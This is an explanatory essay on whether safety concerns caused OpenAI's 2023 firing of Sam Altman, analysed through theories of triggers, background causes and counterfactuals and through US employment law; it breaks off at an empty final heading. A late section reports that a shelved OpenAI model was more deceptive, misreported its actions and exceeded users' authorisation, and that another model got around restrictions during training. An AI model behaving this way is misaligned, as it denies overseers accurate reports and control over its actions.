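# Did safety concerns cause OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman? Triggers, background causes and counterfactuals

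## What did OpenAI's board decide in 2023, and how has it been explained?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, took Altman's side. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take him back. The directors gave few details at the time. Journalists, investors, lawyers and the directors themselves have since offered at least six explanations. They disagree most about whether concern about the safety of AI caused the decision, and that disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "caused" means.

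### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or exceeds human ability across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023), a Washington Post article, reports that investors could earn a return up to a cap, that anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary and could fire its chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on that board.

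The directors who dismissed Altman did not answer to shareholders. OpenAI, Inc., the governing body, was a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, and its independent directors held no equity in the company. Their first duty was to the mission. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, forming a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, in which the nonprofit owns 26 percent.

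At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left in March, and the former congressman Will Hurd left later in the year. The six remaining directors could not agree on any successor, according to *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer in late November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) were founders who worked at the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman, and did not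 tell him or Brockman beforehand.

### From the vote to the reinstatement

The fullest early account of that week is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 25 people. The Japan Times (2023) reprinted it on 11 December, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran it as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to the article, Sutskever and the independent directors had been talking in secret for months.

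Sutskever later described the preparation under oath in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a member of the online forum LessWrong posted. He recalled that the independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo about Altman. He also sent the board a memo critical of Brockman. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not show Altman the memo about him because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. By then he already believed the board should dismiss Altman.

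On the afternoon of Thursday 16 November the four directors held a 15-minute video call, from Washington, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and voted one by one to remove Altman. They moved quickly because they expected him to turn his large network against them if he heard of the plan. About noon the next day Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, expecting Sutskever, and found the independent directors there too. He first asked how he could help, but within hours he had decided to fight his removal.

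In a short public statement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. It named no incident. The statement mentions the mission repeatedly but uses the word "safety" only in describing the job of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive. Brockman lost his chairmanship but was to keep his job; he quit the same day.

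That afternoon the directors told about 15 OpenAI executives that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, objected that the board's duty could not be to let the company die. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought she had put it even more directly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, phoned D'Angelo to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no, and Nadella still did not know why the board had fired Altman.

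On Saturday 18 November D'Angelo and McCauley asked Altman to help stabilise the company. More than two dozen of his supporters gathered at his house to press for his return, and Murati told the board that she could not go on as interim chief executive. Sutskever testified that Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, was in contact with Toner that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had made the approach. He opposed the idea, recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, and said that it was dropped almost at once because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

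Talks on Altman's return broke down on Sunday, mainly over who should join the board, whether Altman should sit on it and whether a law firm should review his leadership. The directors then named Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight Nadella announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a laboratory at Microsoft. By Monday morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might join them there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

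D'Angelo and Altman reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. These terms were better for the outgoing directors than the first offer from Altman's side, which Platformer reported was that all of them resign. The changes became formal on 29 November. Altman wrote that day that OpenAI was still discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there (Fortune, 2023).

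### Six explanations

The board said it fired Altman because it had lost trust in him. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave employees a version of this explanation on 18 November in a memo obtained by De Vynck and colleagues. He blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" and ruled out malfeasance and the company's safety practices as causes. Lightcap had no part in the decision and was relaying what the directors had told executives. In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley made a similar argument, accusing Altman of working against oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying". The new board rejected their claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. When Toner testified in 2026, she still attributed the firing to a pattern of behaviour with no single cause.

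A second explanation appeared in the press within a day. On 18 November, De Vynck and colleagues, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Altman's push to commercialise the technology had clashed with Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI's commitments to safety. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had announced an app store for custom chatbots. The same article contains Lightcap's memo, so it gave both explanations. In December, the New York Times described years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw it as a source of profit and prestige, but it also reported that the four directors believed Altman had been dishonest. Neither newspaper named its sources for the safety explanation.

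On 22 November, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery, Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), was a model that could solve some grade-school maths problems and that some researchers considered a step towards AGI. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources called it one factor among several grievances behind the firing. Platformer then reported that the board had never received such a letter. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*, a source also told The Verge that research progress had played no part in the firing. These denials also came from unnamed people, but nobody has since produced the letter.

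In November and again in its December reconstruction, The New York Times described a struggle over board seats. The directors had quarrelled for months over the three vacancies. In October Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a release and described "frantic corner-cutting" after ChatGPT came out. Altman complained to her. People with knowledge of the conversations said he then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called that "absolutely false", while an OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. The episode supports two explanations, since a director could object to the attempt to remove Toner, to the alleged falsehood, or to both.

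Others point to how Altman treated senior staff. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that senior employees had described him to the board as psychologically abusive and that their complaints were a major factor in the firing. In his memo, which became public only later, Sutskever accused Altman of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever also had a grievance of his own, because Altman had promoted another researcher to his level in October. Two people told the New York Times that Sutskever then warned directors he might quit, a claim his lawyer called "categorically false".

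The last explanation is that effective altruists staged a coup. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider catastrophe from advanced AI one of the most urgent problems. By 18 November, Ron Conway, a venture capitalist close to Altman, had called the firing a "board coup" on X, though he did not mention the movement. Within days, Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' effective altruism in an article for The Information. The links people cite between the directors and the movement are real. De Vynck and colleagues noted that Toner and McCauley worked for think tanks that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on catastrophic AI risk. They also noted that Toner held the board seat once held by the foundation's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky,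 whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever in 2025 about much the same connections, and then about the merger proposal. But affiliation is weak evidence of motive. The proposal reached the board after the vote, and Sutskever, whose complaints helped start the process, was the director who disliked it most.

### What is on the record

Nearly all the early reporting relied on anonymous sources. The investigation that Altman had accepted might have changed that. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and that he would rejoin it. According to the accompanying summary, the previous board fired Altman because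 trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety.

OpenAI released no written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) records that reporters got a summary and a Zoom call on which Taylor, by then the chairman, described the findings. The public therefore has the committee's account of what the lawyers concluded but none of the interviews or documents behind it. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman recalled later directors hearing the details orally, and that a person involved disputed this.

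Sworn evidence about the firing came from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued in February 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the founding mission for profit. The firing was a side issue, but a magistrate judge ruled it relevant, and lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever about it on 1 October 2025. His deposition is the most detailed testimony from any of the four directors, but there are reasons to treat it with caution. He was recalling events from two years earlier, still held a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He also conceded that much of his memo rested on what Murati had told him.

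The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that jurors heard from Toner, on video, and McCauley about the decision to fire Altman. Sutskever testified on 11 May, and the next day Altman disputed the testimony that he was dishonest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told Musk's lawyer that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the trial, so the trial was a poor test of how much that fear had influenced the directors.

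On 18 May the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, so it did not settle the underlying dispute. Even a verdict on the merits would not have settled why the board fired Altman, because Musk's claims concerned what the founders had promised him years before.

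## What can it mean to say that a concern caused a decision?

Two people who agree on every fact about Altman's removal can still disagree about whether safety concerns caused it, so more testimony would not end the argument by itself. A more ordinary dismissal makes this easier to see. An airline finds that a mechanic claimed eight hours on his time sheet for a day he worked five, and dismisses him. A furniture shop might only have docked an employee's pay for the same thing. The airline is stricter because it depends on its mechanics' records. Nobody can recheck every part of an aircraft before it takes off, and a man who falsifies a time sheet may also sign for an inspection he never did.

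The manager can truthfully say that safety did not cause the dismissal, since nobody found a fault in any aircraft. She can also truthfully say that she would have warned him instead of dismissing him if passengers' lives had not depended on his signature. Both can be true because whether a fault prompted the dismissal is a separate question from whether she would have dismissed him if safety had not been at stake.

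### Trigger, background cause and difference-maker

A trigger is the event or finding that set a decision off. In the airline's case it was the false time sheet. People sometimes call this the proximate cause, but in law the "proximate cause" requirement limits responsibility for harm and is separate from the question of whether an act in fact caused the harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law. Something was a trigger if it was new to the people who decided, they began to act after they learned of it, and they acted because of it. Dated messages and minutes are the best evidence. Timing alone is not enough, since the airline might already have been planning to cut its staff.

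A background cause is a standing belief, duty or circumstance without which the trigger would have had less effect or none. We can test for one by imagining the same trigger with a different background and asking whether the reaction would have been weaker. The furniture shop example is a rough version of this test. It also helps to know what the decision-makers had said beforehand about why such things mattered to them. Holding a belief does not make it a background cause. If the airline dismisses everyone who falsifies a time sheet, including accountants, because it hates paying for hours nobody worked, then its concern for safety did not contribute to this dismissal, even if that concern is sincere.

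A factor is a difference-maker, which lawyers call a but-for cause, if the people involved would not have made the decision without it, with everything else kept as nearly as possible the same. The evidence is always indirect, because no one can observe what they would have done without that factor.

One factor can play more than one of these roles. If the airline would have given the mechanic a warning had it not been concerned about safety, that concern was both a background cause and a difference-maker. If it would have dismissed him anyway, but after a month of hesitation, the concern was only a background cause. A trigger can also fail to be a difference-maker, for instance if the manager was already about to dismiss the mechanic for stealing tools.

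### Causes and mere conditions

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré started from the way people talk about causes outside the courts. A fire needs oxygen as well as a lighted match, yet people say that the match caused it. As Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought that people ordinarily divide the factors necessary for an event into causes and "mere conditions", and that this division is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy.

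They relied on two main principles, abnormality and choice. People trace an event back to something out of the ordinary, or to somebody's voluntary act, and are reluctant to trace it further. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, compared the two principles with recent experimental psychology and found they have a sound empirical basis.

By both principles, the false time sheet caused the mechanic's dismissal, and the airline's concern for safety was only a condition. The false entry was unusual and he chose to make it, whereas the airline is always concerned about safety. This may be why "the board had lost trust in him" sounds like a complete explanation of Altman's removal even to people who know the board had an unusual mission.

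But what counts as abnormal depends on the comparison. Directors with a duty to humanity were normal at OpenAI but very abnormal among large technology companies, and someone who compares OpenAI with those companies will be inclined to name the mission as the cause. Hart and Honoré's principles do not settle which comparison to make. Experiments on how people pick out causes also cannot show that the factors people leave out mattered less. The American philosopher David Lewis refused to theorise about how people choose among causes. In *Causation* (Lewis, 1973), he wrote that they single out the abnormal causes, or the ones under human control, or just the ones they want to talk about, and he called this "invidious discrimination". He wanted to know instead what makes something one of the causes.

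The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie had already proposed an answer in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). He imagined a house fire that investigators blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since somebody could have knocked over a lighted oil stove instead. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire with nothing flammable nearby or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie argued that the investigators mean the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the fire, although other sets would also have been enough. He called such a part an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

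In symbols, let A be the short-circuit, X the other conditions that together with A were enough, and Y all the other ways in which the house could have caught fire. Then the house catches fire if and only if (A and X) or Y. Someone who says that A caused the fire is usually claiming four things:

- A fits into a formula of this kind.
- A happened.
- The conditions in X were in place.
- None of the alternatives in Y was present in full.

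The investigators do not have to list everything in X and Y. Mackie pointed out that a person can know someone is at the door without knowing who.

In the mechanic's case, A is the false time sheet. X includes the airline's reliance on written records and the absence of, say, a union agreement that guarantees a warning for a first offence. Y includes a failed drug test. The reliance on records and the time sheet are both INUS conditions, because neither would have got him fired without the other. Likewise, lost trust and concern about safety could both be parts of one sufficient set of conditions for Altman's firing, so they need not be rival explanations. Mackie's formula shows only that this is possible, and we need evidence to tell whether it happened.

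Mackie also argued that a causal question is incomplete until one specifies the range of cases in which the cause is supposed to make a difference, which he called the causal field. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean "Why did he develop it now and not before?", and then exposure to radiation may be the answer. It can also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?", and then radiation cannot be the answer. OpenAI's directors had a duty to the mission throughout Altman's time as chief executive. That duty therefore cannot explain by itself why they removed him in 2023 and not in 2022, but it might explain why they removed a man whom an ordinary company's board would have kept.

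Mackie's analysis runs into trouble when two complete sets of conditions are present at once. Lightning strikes a barn full of straw at the same moment and place that a tramp throws in a burning cigarette. A firing squad puts two bullets through a man's heart simultaneously. Because a complete alternative was present in each case, neither the lightning nor the cigarette, and neither bullet, meets all four of Mackie's conditions. Mackie accepted this, thinking that people hesitate to call either bullet the cause of death and are free to adopt a rule for such cases if they want one.

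Lewis had a different complaint about theories that explain causes by regular connections between events. He thought they tend to confuse a cause with its by-products. For example, quarrels between directors and chief executives over product launches might regularly accompany dismissals without causing them, because distrust leads to both.

### Taking a factor away

Lewis took his own account from a remark by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, that if the cause had not been, the effect "never had existed". One event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. To decide when such claims are true, Lewis compared possible worlds, complete ways things might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "Without the false time sheet, the airline would not have dismissed him" is true if some world with neither the false time sheet nor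 the dismissal is closer to the actual world than any world in which the time sheet was accurate and the airline dismissed him anyway. In effect, one imagines the smallest change that removes the supposed cause and works out what would follow.

This helps to distinguish causes from by-products. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but not the other way round. If the reading had been higher, the barometer would most likely have been faulty. Lewis would therefore normally leave history unchanged until just before the event he wanted to remove. If the quarrel over the launch had not happened, the distrust would still have existed and the board would still have fired Altman.

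The difference-maker test is Lewis's idea of dependence in everyday words. Its great advantage over talk of "the real reason" is that it is definite, but it is harder to apply to a belief than to a time sheet. Lewis limited his analysis to events such as battles, conversations and falls, whereas a director's conviction about AI may have lasted for years. Removing that conviction on the eve of the vote means imagining that she suddenly stops believing what she has believed for a decade, while removing it earlier may mean that she never joins the board.

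The standard case in which the test fails is overdetermination, where two factors are each enough for an outcome, so removing either one alone changes nothing. Suppose a disciplinary panel at the airline learns at the same time that the mechanic falsified his time sheet and that he stole tools, and the rules require dismissal for either offence. If he had committed only one of them, the panel would still have dismissed him. By the simple test neither offence made a difference, even though he was dismissed for misconduct.

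Lewis could deal with a lopsided version of this case. Suppose the manager sees the time sheet first, starts writing a dismissal letter, and cancels a separate inquiry into the missing tools because the man is leaving anyway. Had the time sheet been accurate, the inquiry would have gone ahead and the airline would have dismissed him for theft, so the dismissal does not depend on the time sheet. But it does depend on the letter, because if the manager had not finished it, the man would have stayed, the inquiry having already been cancelled. The letter depends on the time sheet. For Lewis, a cause is anything connected to its effect by a chain of such steps, so the time sheet is a cause of the dismissal and the missing tools are not.

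There is no such chain when the panel hears both charges at once. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside in a footnote, saying he had no firm opinions about them. He later admitted, in *Causation As Influence*, that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails whenever a second potential cause is present, and he changed his mind more than once about how to repair it. Yablo (2000), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, calls these second causes "understudies" and concludes that no version of the counterfactual theory gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

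Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead use a model of the situation that leaves open whether the effect occurred, and ask whether the effect will occur if the cause does. In the panel's case, we can leave open both the verdict and the theft, and the rules then lead from the false time sheet to dismissal. The same reasoning works for the theft, so on this approach both offences caused the dismissal. Andreas and Guenther say their analysis handles overdetermination and a wide range of other cases.

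Whatever the right theory of causation, a factor may have been one of the causes of Altman's firing even if the difference-maker test shows that the board would have fired him without it. Anyone using the test also has to remove factors together as well as one at a time. In Mackie's example of a man shot with two bullets, neither bullet was necessary for his death, but it was necessary that at least one of them hit him.

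Whether a factor made a difference also depends on how the event is described. Lewis observed that if Socrates had fled Athens and been killed by a lion, he would have died a different death, even though "the death of Socrates" would describe that one as well. Suppose that without some factor, the board would have removed Altman in, say, March 2024 instead. Some people will say the factor made no difference because he would have lost his job either way, while others will say it did because the decision of 16 November would not have happened without it.

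Lewis's chains also make too many things count as causes. OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they wanted AGI to benefit everyone. Without that wish there would have been no nonprofit board, and without the board there would have been no vote. A concern for humanity therefore starts a chain that ends in Altman's removal, and it would do so even if the four directors had voted purely out of personal dislike. Yablo makes the general objection that an event need not cause everything that its effects cause. People arguing about the firing want to know about the directors' concerns in 2023, not the founders' in 2015.

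### What makes a trigger work

The closest philosophical concept to a background cause is what the philosopher Fred Dretske called a structuring cause. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), he distinguished it from a triggering cause, the event that comes just before an effect. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes because they make moving the mouse have that effect.

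Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the same distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature in the house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the trigger. But the thermostat turns on the heater, and not the washing machine, because somebody wired it that way. In Ludwig's version, the structuring cause is the person's act of wiring it, and the resulting wiring is the necessary condition.

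For the airline, the wiring corresponds to the habit of treating every false record as serious, and the structuring cause might be an accident years ago that taught managers to do so. An explanation of the OpenAI board's decision would have to distinguish a director's disposition to react strongly to being misled from the cause of that disposition. The cause might have been a belief about AI, but it might equally have been an earlier experience on another board.

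Dretske tried to explain how beliefs can cause behaviour even though nerves and muscles produce every movement, but Ludwig thinks he failed. A thermostat reliably does one thing when the temperature falls, whereas a belief affects what people do only in combination with their other beliefs and desires. Ludwig gives the example of believing that someone has insulted you. A timid person may do nothing, while a quick-tempered person may return the insult or plan the other person's downfall.

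Beliefs about AI can likewise support opposite decisions. A director who fears a catastrophe may want to remove a chief executive she distrusts, but she may also want to keep him because she expects his departure to scatter the staff among less careful companies. Showing that she held the belief is therefore not enough to show that it moved her towards dismissal.

Ludwig also doubts that explanations of what people do are about the past. Even if a person had come into existence only five minutes ago, we would still explain his actions by his reasons. Dretske holds that a brain state acquires its content, or meaning, when learning recruits it to produce a certain movement. Ludwig objects that by the time the state has that content, it already produces the movement, so the content cannot explain why it does. These objections count against Dretske's theory of belief but not against the distinction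 itself. They are also a reason to look for a background cause in what the directors thought in the autumn of 2023, for which the charter and the organisation's history are only indirect evidence.

### Fired rather than what?

Jonathan Schaffer, another American philosopher, argued in 2005 that the claim "the time sheet caused the dismissal" is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes his proposal as the fullest of three. Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation inspired the view that a cause brings about one effect *rather than* another. Christopher Hitchcock's work suggested that one cause *rather than* another brings about the effect. Schaffer's proposal includes both the contrast between causes and the contrast between effects.

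Suppose the airline dismisses people for any false entry, however small. Then it dismissed the mechanic because he claimed three extra hours rather than none, but not because he claimed three rather than one, since one would have been enough. Similarly, a board might dismiss a chief executive because he misled it rather than telling it everything, or because he misled it far more than executives usually do, which is a different accusation.

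What we compare the effect with matters even more, because "Why did the board fire Altman?" contains several questions. One is why the directors fired him rather than warned him. They had lost confidence in him, and a warning does little good if you can't believe the reply. The stakes could also have played a part, since a director who thinks a mistake might be irreversible may be unwilling to wait and see whether someone improves. We would need evidence to know whether any director reasoned that way.

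Another question is why they fired him in November. Part of the answer is that the independent directors had Sutskever's memo by then, and four votes were enough on the shrunken board. They gave no notice because they feared what Altman would do if he heard of the plan. That reason was tactical, and directors who had never thought about AI risk could have shared it. So even if the directors' beliefs about AI help to explain why they thought a warning insufficient, those beliefs may have nothing to do with the date or the secrecy.

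Critics point out that contrasts help when the original question was ambiguous, but the question about the two bullets is not. Even when we specify that the man died rather than survived, it is still unclear what to say about each bullet. Some philosophers also insist that whether one event caused another is a plain fact that does not depend on the comparison the person asking has in mind. And it is easy to choose a contrast that produces the answer one wants. For a claim about the board to be informative, the alternative should be something the directors could realistically have done, such as leaving Altman in his job, with or without a warning.

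### Nine claims about the firing

"Safety concern" is as ambiguous as "caused". It can mean an objection to a particular product or process (for instance, that the company released a model without a proper review), a belief that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, or a sense of duty to OpenAI's mission. A director could object to a careless release without expecting a catastrophe, fear catastrophe without objecting to any OpenAI product, or feel bound by the mission mainly because she wanted the benefits of AI to reach everyone.

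Pairing the three kinds of concern with the three causal roles gives nine claims, each of which could be true or false. In all of them, "fired" means that the board removed Altman rather than leaving him in the job.

| Kind of safety concern | As trigger | As background cause | As difference-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to a product or process | The directors moved to fire Altman because they learned of a fault in a particular product, release or review. | Earlier objections to particular products or reviews led the directors to react more strongly to a later event that was not about safety. | If the directors had had no objection to any product or process, they would not have fired Altman. |
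| Belief that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm | The directors moved to fire Altman because some new event or warning persuaded them that a catastrophe had become more likely. | Because the directors already thought AI could be catastrophic, they reacted more strongly to evidence that Altman was not candid. | Directors who did not believe this, but knew the same things about Altman, would not have fired him. |
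| Felt duty to the mission | The directors moved to fire Altman because they saw something he had done as a breach of the mission. | Because the directors felt bound to put the mission first, they reacted more strongly to evidence that he was not candid. | Directors who felt no such duty, but knew the same things about Altman, would not have fired him. |

Several of these claims can be true together, and a claim can be true of one director and false of another. They also need different evidence. If the board had received the Q* letter that Reuters reported and acted on it, that would have supported the claim that a new warning about catastrophe triggered the firing, but it would not have shown that the directors were acting on a complaint about a product already on sale. When the special committee said in 2024 that the firing was not about product safety, it was denying that the directors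 had objected to a product. That statement does not address whether a sense of duty to the mission made them less patient.

Overdetermination can also occur within the table. A director might fear a catastrophe and also feel bound by the mission, and either might have been enough to make her vote as she did. Both claims in the difference-maker column would then be false of her, because removing either concern alone would not have changed her vote. But she would have voted the other way if she had had neither concern, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the two negative results that safety was irrelevant to her.

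### A safety finding as the trigger

A product fault is the easiest kind of trigger to check, and the evidence is fairly clear for one decision OpenAI has made since Altman's firing. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, after internal tests found problems. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond what people had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authorisation or reporting on its work.

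Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when it was unsafe to do so. The model was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", giving up when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain told the Journal the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal's story did not identify.

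This passes the test for a trigger. OpenAI had planned a release, its staff found something new about what it was going to release, and the company then cancelled it and gave the finding as its reason. Nothing so direct is on record for November 2023, when the decision was about a person. The cases also differ in who made the decision, because the company cancelled the release and the press coverage does not mention any role for the board. The evidence about the cancellation comes mostly from OpenAI, which had an interest in appearing careful after a summer of security incidents.

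It is less certain that the test results also made a difference. On 20 September a different OpenAI model got around restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, and the company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Free Press Journal also mentions months of scrutiny and calls to slow down from industry leaders, including Altman. OpenAI might still have missed its October date even if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed every evaluation.

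## How much must a motive contribute to count as the cause?

American judges often have to decide whether an employer treated someone badly for an unlawful reason when it also had lawful ones. The rules on how much the unlawful reason must have contributed, and on which side has to prove it, vary by statute. These rules did not govern Altman's removal, since no law stopped OpenAI's directors from dismissing a chief executive over safety. But they are more exact than most of the argument about the firing, and they clarify what each side would have to show.

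### A motivating factor

In 1982 partners at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse proposed Ann Hopkins, a senior manager in Washington, for partnership. She was the only woman among 88 candidates, and seven of the firm's 662 partners were women. She had helped win a $25 million State Department contract, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of winning major contracts. Of the 32 partners who commented on her, 13 supported her and eight opposed her. The firm put her candidacy on hold, and her office later declined to propose her again.

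Partners who supported Hopkins and partners who opposed her both said she was harsh with staff. Some of their comments were about her sex. One partner recommended "a course at charm school", and the man who explained the decision to her advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely". Hopkins sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from treating an employee worse "because of" sex. The trial judge found that the complaints about her manner were genuine and that stereotypes about women had also influenced the firm.

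The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, said that sex was a motivating factor if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision and answering truthfully, would have included that the candidate was a woman. This test does not depend on what the employer would have decided if the candidate had been a man. Brennan thought it was a mistake to read "because of" as requiring a but-for cause. He gave an example much like Mackie's two bullets, in which two forces push an object and either would have moved it alone. A but-for test implies that neither force caused the movement.

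Under this test, safety would count as a cause of the OpenAI firing if a director who answered honestly on 16 November 2023 would have mentioned it among her reasons, even as a minor one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but thought Brennan's approach came close to abolishing the need to prove causation. She wanted direct evidence that the decision-makers had given the unlawful factor substantial weight.

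Even on Brennan's test, a remark that reveals an attitude does not prove that the attitude affected the decision. Hopkins also showed that the firm had asked partners for comments, relied heavily on them and never disowned the sexist ones. Similarly, a director's published views on AI risk are evidence of what she believed, but showing that she relied on them in voting to remove Altman would require evidence connecting them to the vote.

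### The same decision anyway

A factor may motivate a decision without changing it. Fred Doyle was an untenured teacher in the Mt. Healthy school district in Ohio. He had argued with a colleague, who slapped him, and with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they served him. He had also sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. In February 1971 he told a radio station about his principal's memorandum on how teachers should dress. About a month later the superintendent recommended that the school board not rehire him, and the board agreed. When Doyle asked for reasons, the superintendent cited a lack of tact and gave the radio call and the gesture as examples.

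The lower courts ordered the school board to reinstate Doyle because the First Amendment protected his call and the call had played a substantial part in the board's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). The justices worried that a teacher with a poor record could protect his job by making a controversial call just before the board met. Under their rule, Doyle first had to prove that the call was a motivating factor. The board could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the call. *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, an online article from Middle Tennessee State University, calls this the "same-decision defense".

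In Hopkins's case six justices applied much the same rule, so the firm had a chance to show that it would have put her on hold anyway. The school board won after the Supreme Court sent Doyle's case back, but the judge who reheard Hopkins's case in 1990 decided that the firm had not proved this and ordered it to make her a partner.

An employer that uses this defence must show that the lawful reason motivated it at the time and was enough on its own to produce the decision. As Brennan put it, proving that a decision would have been justified is different from proving that the employer would have made it. So even a long list of Altman's alleged failings does not show that OpenAI's directors would have acted on them if they had cared less about safety.

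Brennan expected employers to produce some objective evidence of what they would have done. Justice Byron White thought believable testimony from the employer could be enough. Their disagreement matters for the OpenAI case because the best evidence of what the directors would have done in other circumstances is likely to come from the directors themselves.

Congress changed the rule for Title VII in 1991. An employee now wins by proving that sex, race, colour, religion or national origin was a motivating factor, even if there were others. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without that factor still loses, but the court can order fewer remedies.

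### But-for cause

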